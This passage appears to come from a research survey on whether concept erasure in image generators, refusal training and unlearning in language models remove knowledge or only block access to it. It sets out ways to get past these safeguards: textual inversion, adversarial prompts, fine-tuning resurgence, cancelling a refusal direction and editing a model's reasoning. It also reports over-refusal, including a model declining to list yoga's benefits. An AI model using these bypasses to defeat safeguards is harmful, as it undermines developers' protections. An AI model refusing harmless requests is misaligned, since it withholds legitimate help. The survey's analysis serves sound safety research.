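- Completion lets the original generator run for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and gives the half-finished picture to the erased one.
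- Inpainting blanks out the middle of a finished picture of the concept and has the erased generator fill it in.

The table shows the percentage of the resulting images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on images of concepts the developer had not erased, where higher is better.

| Method | Named in prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Inpainting | Other concepts |
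|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
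| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt names the concept, with no more than 4.4% of the images showing it. Under textual inversion, that figure rises to 71.2% for UCE but stays at 0.6% for gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent does much more damage to other concepts, on which its accuracy is 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Trying to erase Van Gogh with gradient ascent also spoiled pictures of churches and pictures in the style of Picasso.

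The three methods that best resist textual inversion also do the most harm to other concepts. Part of their resistance may therefore come from general damage, since a generator that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse. But general damage can't explain all of it, because after gradient ascent the generator still draws other concepts recognisably about half the time and almost never draws the erased one.

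The noise probe doesn't require searching for a special input, and much of its effect comes from ordinary randomness. Lu and colleagues' standard sampler, the procedure that runs the cleaning steps, adds no fresh noise. When they replaced it with DDPM, a common sampler that does add noise, the concept already appeared in 13% of images for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. Anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can make this change without altering the prompt or retraining the model.

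Lu and colleagues also tracked what the models drew in place of a concept as the erasure was gradually strengthened. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily towards one consistent substitute, while with both versions of ESD they became varied, much like pictures made without a prompt. This fits the proposed split between destruction and avoidance only loosely, because an edit that merely redirects a name can also produce a consistent substitute, as UCE does by design when it sends a concept to a fixed guide.

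### Why the probes disagree

The probes enter the generator at different points, and each erasure method protects some points better than others. RECE edits the generator against embeddings that revive the concept, and it resists adversarial prompts fairly well, producing the concept in 7.2% of cases. But a half-finished picture bypasses the text and goes straight to the image network, and RECE's generator completes the concept from such pictures in up to 45.4% of cases. STEREO resists textual inversion, producing the concept in 6.3% of cases, but its rate on half-finished pictures rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original generator runs for ten steps instead of five.

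The size of the search also matters. Textual inversion can set every number in an embedding freely, and Lu and colleagues fitted each embedding to 100 pictures. An adversarial prompt can use only tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary. This is probably one reason UCE's figure is 71.2% on the first test and 26.8% on the second.

Some probes also start the erased generator from a picture that the original generator has half finished. By the tenth step, the original may have settled where a church's tower and roof will go, so the erased generator has to fill in only the detail. But this help doesn't guarantee that the concept returns. From the same kind of half-finished pictures, UCE's generator completed the concept in 62.1% of cases and gradient ascent's did so in 3.2%.

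Lu and colleagues did not test a generator that had never been trained on churches, so how one would do is unknown. It might well do better than a generator edited with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent pushes a generator away from churches, and can push it too far, rather than returning it to the state it was in before it was trained on them.

Inpainting leaves the most of the concept visible from the start, because the blank square covers only about 19% of the picture. The classifier sees the whole result, and most of a church is still there whatever the generator puts in the gap. Unsurprisingly, every method scores above 60%, not far below the unedited generator's 77.7%. A better measure is how closely the filled-in part alone matches the concept. Lu and colleagues scored this with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a text. The unedited generator scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, the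 task vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. The generator edited with the task vector still filled in recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, even though the method resists textual inversion well.

The conference version adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in half-finished pictures, steers each cleaning step towards that concept. Lu and colleagues found that this brought out traces of concepts even in generators that had withstood the other probes. But some of those traces may come from the classifier, which has learned what the concept looks like. Their overall conclusion, that most existing methods rely on avoidance, is better supported by the probes that use ordinary prompts and by Pham and colleagues' controls.

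### Training the concept back in

These probes all leave the generator's weights unchanged. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, instead fine-tuned generators after UCE or ESD had erased ten objects and five artists' styles. One test used DreamBooth, a standard way to teach a generator a new subject from a few pictures. The other reversed ESD's training target to steer the generator towards the erased concept.

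| Object recognised, average in % | Before erasure | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods merely suppress concepts. Their DreamBooth results don't establish this, because DreamBooth trains the generator on pictures of the target, which breaks the rule that a test must not teach what it tests for. They also had no comparison with a generator that had never been trained on the target, so the results don't show how much DreamBooth taught. In some cases it clearly taught a lot. After UCE had erased Caravaggio's style, DreamBooth raised the similarity score to 0.884, compared with 0.233 for the original generator. Chain saws rose from 0% to 98.5%, above the original 77.3%. The effect was also erratic. Golf balls, which UCE had barely suppressed,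 fell from 68.5% to 15% after DreamBooth.

The reversed ESD test is more informative because its training signal comes from a model's own predictions. Liu and Zhang write that it uses signals within the erased models, though the notation in their formula could also refer to the original generator. In that case, the training itself would supply the erased concepts. If the signal does come from the erased generator, the test is strong evidence that ESD had left the objects it targeted in the weights, because they returned to their original level.

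The same test had uneven results on UCE. French horns rose from 2.5% to 99.3%, but tench, a kind of fish, rose only from 0% to 4.5%. This may be because reversed ESD amplifies whatever effect the object's name still has on the image. If UCE has completely redirected the name, little is left to amplify, even when the generator can still draw the object from another input.

Liu and Zhang also report restoring a concept in less than seven minutes on one graphics card. The concept was "cassette player", which the original generator drew recognisably in only 6.8% of images, so this time is a poor guide to how long a full recovery takes.

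### Concepts that return by accident

A fairer test is to train the generator on something other than the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts and then fine-tuned the generators on other material of the same general kind. For instance, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained on pictures of different celebrities. They call the return of an erased concept under such training "concept resurgence".

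The tests covered UCE, ESD and five other methods. SDD and EraseDiff are fine-tuning methods with aims similar to ESD's. SalUn and SHS identify the weights that matter most to the concept, then fine-tune those. MACE combines a closed-form edit of cross-attention with fine-tuning of small sets of added weights. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once.

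The figures below show how often, in percent, the unwanted content appeared before and after the extra training.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | not measured |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
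| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the clearest evidence of access blocks in this literature. EraseDiff's generator drew none of the 100 celebrities before the extra training and 69.3% afterwards. A generator can't learn what a particular actor looks like from the pictures of other people used in that training, so the celebrities' faces must have been in the weights throughout. As with circuit breaking, a user could undo the erasure by accident.

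Some of the other figures are weak evidence about resurgence because the erasure had failed at the start. After SalUn, the generator still produced the objects in 83.1% of images before any extra training. UCE had hardly suppressed unsafe content, so the small rise from 64.9% to 67.0% is not evidence of robustness. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE works best on concepts closely tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name, and that unsafe content is too abstract for it. They left SDD out of the unsafe-content test because its erasure had ruined the generator's ability to draw anything.

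Objects erased with MACE were hard to recover, as were celebrities, objects and Iron Man erased with UCE. With UCE, fine-tuning small added sets of weights brought nothing back, and fine-tuning all the weights brought back very little. These results seem to contradict those of Pham and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues, who found UCE among the easiest methods to get past.

The small case shows how both results can be true. A training step on an input x changes the table by some multiple of rxᵀ, where r is the error in the value. This changes the value of "church" by the same multiple of r, scaled by the overlap between x and the embedding of "church". In the small case, the embeddings of "building" and the description don't overlap with that of "church", so training on them never reconnects the word to its old value. The description still produces a church, as it always did. Real embeddings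 overlap somewhat, which may explain the slight resurgence. Resistance to unrelated fine-tuning therefore shows only that the name stays disconnected, not that the model can no longer produce the picture.

ESD's results look more like the toy memory of the previous section, where one shared disturbance hid many facts and retraining on some of them recovered the rest. If fine-tuning to erase 100 celebrities mostly trains the generator not to respond to famous names in general, then training on other famous names could undo it. Resurgence after ESD increased with the number of concepts erased together, which fits this explanation. The other six methods showed no such trend.

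Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical account based on a simplified, linear generator. They prove that the part of a fine-tuning update that falls within the erased directions has a size of at least

2 √(1 − αₜ) · √γ

where αₜ measures how much of the picture survives at noise step t, and γ is the smallest overlap between the directions of the fine-tuning data and the erased ones. The bound is zero if even one of the fine-tuning directions misses the erased ones entirely, so it promises less than their summary, which says that any overlap is enough. The proof also assumes that the erased directions contain nothing when fine-tuning begins. Whatever then appears in them is new learning. The result shows that an erased part of a network can become active again, but it can't explain why a particular actor's face should return.

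In the tests on objects, a generator sometimes drew an erased object, such as a car, when the prompt asked for a different one, such as an aeroplane. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one test each, but not with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff. Tests that only use prompts naming the erased concept would miss this effect.

Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO did best in Lu and colleagues' probes, but neither Liu and Zhang nor Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned generators treated with those methods. These studies therefore don't show whether the methods removed more than UCE does or built a stronger block that further training would undo.

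### Newer cross-attention methods

Work published in 2026 has improved how well these edits suppress a concept and how much they spare. Novello and Tonello's method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the UCE loss, which drives 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights in large generators to zero. They designed it because closed-form edits work poorly at that scale. The keys and values use 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in the larger Stable Diffusion XL. When they used UCE to erase Van Gogh's style from the larger model, CLIP still recognised it in 86% of the pictures, compared with 72% for SPACE. However, SPACE did more damage to other styles, with recognition of Picasso's falling from 100% to 58%.

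On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Novello and Tonello tested the removal of nudity with prompts designed to get past safeguards. The original generator produced nude images for 98.2% of one set of these prompts, compared with 65.3% with UCE and 27.7% with SPACE. They define robustness as resistance to adversarial prompts and did not retrain the generator, so their results don't show whether the concept would return under the kind of training that Suriyakumar and colleagues used. Later training can still change a weight that has been set to zero.

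*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) describes a method called CARE, which changes the cross-attention values while the generator is making a picture and leaves the weights unchanged. It subtracts from each value the part that lies along a direction specific to the target, after adjusting that direction to avoid features shared with concepts worth keeping. When CARE erased the actor Bruce Lee, the similarity between the pictures and his name fell from 30.8 to 18.4, while pictures of Tom Cruise changed less than under the earlier method CARE builds on.

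Upman and colleagues' main experiments measure how well CARE suppresses the target and preserves everything else. They don't include fine-tuning, but that test would add little because CARE leaves all the original weights in place. CARE therefore blocks access to the target, and anyone who has the weights can run the generator without CARE.

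## What does refusal training leave in place?

Unlike CARE, refusal training changes a language model's weights. This affects how the model responds to a request, but most of the evidence suggests that the knowledge needed to answer stays in place. Refusal training therefore blocks access to that knowledge, and in several open-weight models researchers can disable much of the block by changing a single direction in the activations.

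### How developers train refusal

Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on requests paired with suitable replies. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open-weight model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the safety part of this training. NVIDIA collected unsafe prompts, including some with common tricks for getting past safeguards, and balanced them with safe ones. It wrapped the unsafe prompts in instructions that lead to appropriate refusals, and used a classifier to filter the replies. The replies vary with the subject, and those to prompts about self-harm encourage the person to contact a suicide-prevention helpline.

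Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does this. Its older method rewarded a model for correctly refusing or complying. The newer one, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives each answer the reward

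r = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Detailed instructions for a weapon have s = 0 and earn nothing, however helpful they are. A polite refusal that suggests safe alternatives can have s = 1 and a moderate h. The reward depends only on the request and the final answer. A model that knows a dangerous procedure and a model that has never seen it earn the same reward for the same refusal, so the training gives the first model no reason to lose what it knows.

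In one example, Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained with the older method, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It refused the blunter request and fully answered the more neutral one. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the wording was neutral. Withholding them makes GPT-5 safer to use, but doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

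Refusal also takes very little training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, complied with only 2% to 3% of the harmful requests in one test set after training on 256 safety examples. So few examples can cover only a small fraction of the hazardous material in a model's pre-training data. They must teach the model a general response to requests of a certain kind, and the model easily applies that response too broadly. A model trained on 256 stock refusals answered only 48% of harmless requests that were worded to resemble harmful ones, and one trained on 2,048 answered only 16%. A model trained on 256 examples that gave reasons for refusing, without the stock phrases, answered 71%.

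Later training can weaken the effect of refusal training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked safety during the training of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes copies saved at many points in the process. On one benchmark, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe. Fine-tuning on example replies reduced this to 3.0%, the next stage raised it, and the rate for the finished model was 3.9%.

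### A direction for refusal

If refusal is a general response, it may leave a common trace in the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one by comparing 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

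Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. The second number might represent the subject of the request, and changing the first would not affect it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but Arditi and colleagues found a direction of this kind in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Cancelling the direction made refusals much rarer, and the models produced unsafe answers. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one of Google's Gemma models declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

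General ability barely changed. With the direction cancelled, the largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. On school mathematics it scored 90.8%, compared with 91.2%. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

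This experiment meets the requirement that a test must not teach the model what it is testing for, because Arditi and colleagues used harmful requests without answers to them. The content of the unsafe answers therefore came from the models' own weights. Arditi and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless, much as training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking.

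But the unsafe answers were not necessarily accurate. A classifier checked them only for harmful content. The paper's main example is an invented news story that defames a president, which takes writing skill but no hazardous knowledge. The steady MMLU scores suggest that general factual knowledge survived, but MMLU doesn't specifically test dangerous subjects.

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents, which might be refusal, harm or danger. The 2025 paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changes an internal signal of how harmful those requests are. A model can apparently still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

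*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tried to separate the harmfulness and refusal directions by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". However, the researchers agree in an online discussion of the paper that the refusal direction may work by making refusal words such as "No" more likely. If so, an unchanged "No" is little evidence of how the model judged the request.

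### What refusal depends on

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked where the refusal direction comes from and which information affects it. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 because copies saved before and after refusal training can be compared.

The base model already has a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between this direction and the finished model's refusal direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Random directions matched to the natural spread of the activations mostly stayed below 0.070. So the base model contained a weak precursor, but post-training built most of the refusal direction. Directions that track moral content changed much less over the same training, with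 a cosine of about 0.757.

Even if refusal training creates a new direction, the ability to refuse may not be entirely new. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a short opening ending in "Okay" moved the OLMo 3 base model towards the selective refusals of its fine-tuned versions. Pre-training may already supply much of what a model needs to recognise and refuse a harmful request, while refusal training makes refusal the usual response.

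When Reblitz-Richardson cancelled the finished model's refusal direction, its refusal rate on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to 0%. Its accuracy on 48 questions of moral judgment went from 75% to 73%, a difference of about one question. Probes that detect moral content in the activations remained 100% accurate.

These results show that a model can lose its refusals and still judge right and wrong. They are only indirect evidence about whether it keeps hazardous knowledge, because a model could judge theft and cruelty well without knowing any virology. But they do show that cancelling the direction is a narrow change, which makes widespread loss of knowledge less likely.

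Another experiment helps to explain why the change is so narrow. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how much of the full effect on refusal and on moral judgment carried over. Swapping only 16 dimensions of moral content carried over 66% of the effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction had about as much influence on refusal as all 16 dimensions together. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly simple signal of harm and to be unaffected by much of what the model represents about right and wrong. However, the sample is small, and the confidence interval for one measure of the difference, from −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero.

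A simple signal would also explain why OLMo 3 often fails to refuse harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. In a test where requests had similar wording but increasingly harmful purposes, the model refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones.

### One direction or several

The finding holds better for some models than for others. Reblitz-Richardson ran the same test on three models with a separate set of harmful requests. OLMo 3 started with a higher refusal rate on this set.

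| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

In Llama, cancelling the direction cut refusals by only about half and clearly damaged moral judgment. Cancelling random directions of the same size left moral judgment at about 75%, so general disruption can't explain the damage. Llama's refusals appear to draw on a wider range of moral content, so the direction that controls them carries some of that content.

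Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. One candidate turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and another turned none. A third stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model produce nonsense. Even in OLMo 3, the result depends on how thoroughly researchers cancel the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson canceled it at only one layer, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Of the 100 requests, the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused.

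Models also refuse for many reasons besides safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

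Yet strengthening almost any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect: the model refused more and more requests, including harmless ones. The refusals differed in style. For example, one direction produced warnings about illegality, and another produced short replies saying that the model didn't understand. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal, which would explain the similar effect, and many other features specific to a few kinds.

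Cancelling a direction measured from one kind of refusal usually had little effect on the others, while cancelling a direction measured from all 11 kinds together stopped between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more than one direction. Each model it tested had a cone, a region spanned by up to five perpendicular directions, in which every direction affects refusal.

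These findings are compatible. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one direction is enough to stop most refusals in many models. That result can hold even if refusal involves more than one direction, and in some models changing one isn't enough.

### Would a more distributed refusal remove more?

A refusal spread over many directions should be harder to cancel, but that alone would not bring it closer to removal. The toy memory shows why. Suppose that every key contains five shared parts, u₁ to u₅, and that the developer ties a separate disturbance to each. The blocked weights are

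W − c₁g₁u₁ᵀ − … − c₅g₅u₅ᵀ

Someone who cancels one disturbance still gets wrong answers because of the other four. But eᵢ, the part of the key that belongs to a single fact, is perpendicular to all five shared parts, so multiplying the blocked weights by eᵢ gives the stored answer vᵢ exactly, no matter how many disturbances the developer adds.

Refusal in GPT-OSS is distributed, with no single direction controlling it, but it still blocks access to knowledge rather than removing it. Reblitz-Richardson reversed some refusals by changing the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. When the reasoning presented requests as acceptable, the model complied with 6 of 10 that it had always refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat. When the reasoning presented harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all 7. The samples are tiny, but they show that changing the text of a model's reasoning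 can reverse a refusal that is hard to cancel in the activations.

The Llama result suggests another way a block could come closer to removal. If undoing a refusal damaged the knowledge behind it, an attacker would have to restore that knowledge, which is the practical test of removal. But Reblitz-Richardson found damage to Llama's moral judgment, which someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't need. For this effect to protect against misuse, undoing the refusal would have to damage the hazardous knowledge itself.

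Some researchers are trying to make refusal depend on more of what the model represents. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, in both the prompt and the response, because some attacks work by suppressing those signals. The paper reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Such a model may refuse more reliably, but the method still acts on whether the model answers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests making refusal respond to the broader moral content that already guides the model's judgment, but hasn't tested whether this would make refusal harder to undo.

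### The same question in two forms

The most direct evidence that refusal leaves hazardous knowledge in place comes from the WMDP benchmark. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave its questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms. The first was the usual multiple-choice form, with an instruction to reply with a single letter. For the second, they removed the four options and reworded any question that didn't make sense without them. They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, because a model may refuse on one attempt and answer on the next.

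Llama refused about 10% of open questions, and Qwen about 1%. Both models refused almost none of the multiple-choice questions, even those they usually refused in open form. Each model's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether or not it tended to refuse the open version. If refusal training had removed the knowledge behind the refused questions, the models should have done worse on them.

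The comparison is imperfect because Epifantsev and colleagues used the original WMDP questions. A model can guess the answers to many of these from the options, and correct guesses could hide some loss of knowledge. But a loss large enough to matter would probably have lowered accuracy on the refused questions at least slightly.

The researchers then looked for what suppresses the refusals, using 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when given options. They measured the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals do ("I cannot ..."). When the prompt included the options but didn't say how to answer, the probability was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 0.05. Adding a sentence that only described the question as multiple choice had much less effect.

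Part of that fall is unsurprising, because an instruction to write one letter makes every other opening less likely. The activations give some evidence of a deeper change. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction fell from 0.11 to 0.12 in that form to below 0.04 in multiple-choice form, which is close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Openly harmful requests scored about 0.34. In Qwen the difference was much smaller, and the samples were too small to be conclusive.

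Epifantsev and colleagues also tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal. They switched off the ten parts of Llama's attention layers that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. This only weakly supports the explanation, because refusal remained unlikely in Llama and hardly returned at all in Qwen.

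A model can refuse most open-ended questions about a hazardous subject and still score well on WMDP. Unlearning methods are meant to lower that score too, so they have to change more than whether the model refuses.

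## How do unlearning methods change a language model?

Unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model on a forget set and a retain set, which are examples of what it should lose and of what it should keep. Training lowers a loss with a term for each:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here α sets how much the retain set counts. The main methods differ mostly in the forget term, which measures either the text the model produces or the activations at a chosen layer, not whether a fact is still in the weights. Training can therefore lower the loss without erasing anything, by teaching the model to disrupt its own processing whenever it detects the topic. This disruption seems to account for much of the effect of representation misdirection, the best-studied method.

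### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training makes the right answers more probable, and gradient ascent makes them less probable. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The loss is

L_GA = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set

The loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore never reaches a point where the model has forgotten enough. Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the model forgets. If p is the probability of the correct token and z is its score, the slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01.

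*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set − α · average of log p(y|x) over the retain set

The second term protects other knowledge but doesn't stop the first from diverging. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, the questions about invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, both methods took six training steps to come closest to a model that had never been trained on those authors, and then got much worse. A developer would have to stop training at the right step, which varied from task to task with no clear pattern.

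Unlearning can also destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation while removing little of the hazardous knowledge it targets. Li and colleagues tried LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on other answers, on an open-weight model called Zephyr-7B. The model's score on WMDP's hazardous biology questions fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while its score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

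Both losses depend only on how probable the model makes certain text, so neither requires the stored facts to be removed. A model can lose the ability to write something and still understand it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension intact.

### Negative preference optimization

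Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the loss so that the push fades. It comes from a kind of training in which the developer shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the one the model should forget. With p₀ for the original model's probability and β for a positive number that the developer chooses, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

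This approaches zero as p does, so it has a floor. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

If the original model gave the right token a probability of 0.9 and β is 1, the push on the token's score changes as follows.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Weight w | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

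As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that could make a model forget 10% of the authors while keeping most of its general ability. With careful tuning, it could make the model forget 90%. Forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test, which compared the models' outputs but not their weights, could not distinguish the treated model from one never trained on the forgotten authors.

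Increasing the retain term's weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the NPO term changes its content. The treated model answered questions about forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong details, much as a model never trained on them might.

The fading push makes NPO stable, but it can also leave facts in the model. Once some change to the model has made the right answer improbable, w is close to zero and the forget term hardly changes the weights any further, even if the fact is still stored.

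### Training on other answers

A developer can also train the model to give a different answer, ỹ, to each question in the forget set:

L_other = −average of log p(ỹ|x)

The replacement may be "I don't know" or a plausible falsehood. As in refusal training, the loss for giving the replacement is the same whether the model knows the truth or never knew it. The habit of answering "I don't know" also spreads in a similar way to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to give this answer also gave it to common-sense questions.

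Training on falsehoods adds information to the model. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, a paper from the EMNLP conference, call this obfuscation and argue that it buries a fact without removing it. They define unlearning by uncertainty: the treated model should be as unsure of the answer as a model trained without the fact. Their measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

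where the sum runs over the possible answers. If there are five possible birthplaces and a model has no idea which is right, each has a probability of 1/5 and H is 1.61. If obfuscation leaves the model split evenly between the true birthplace and one false one, H is only 0.69. Anyone who can rule out the false one then has the true one.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with ten real people, whom the model had to forget two at a time. They examined WHP+, an obfuscation method. It has a teacher model write passages about unrelated people, puts the target's name into them and trains on the result. Their own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each target and trains the model to find every option equally likely:

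L = Σ KL(p ‖ uniform) over the forget set + Σ KL(p ‖ p₀) over the retain set

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term keeps the model's answers about other people close to its original ones.

| | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions the model declines to answer | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (chance is 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
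| Multiple-choice entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Says yes to true statements | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Says yes to new false statements | 47.7% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy on nearby facts | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

The multiple-choice result supports the claim that WHP+ buries facts. The model answered open questions wrongly, but it picked the right option much more often than chance when it saw the options. For one pair of people it scored 71.8%, higher than the original model's 48.7%. The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence against WHP+ than Sun and colleagues suggest. The model's score on true statements stayed at 100%, but it said yes to every question that named a target, so its answers don't show what it knew.

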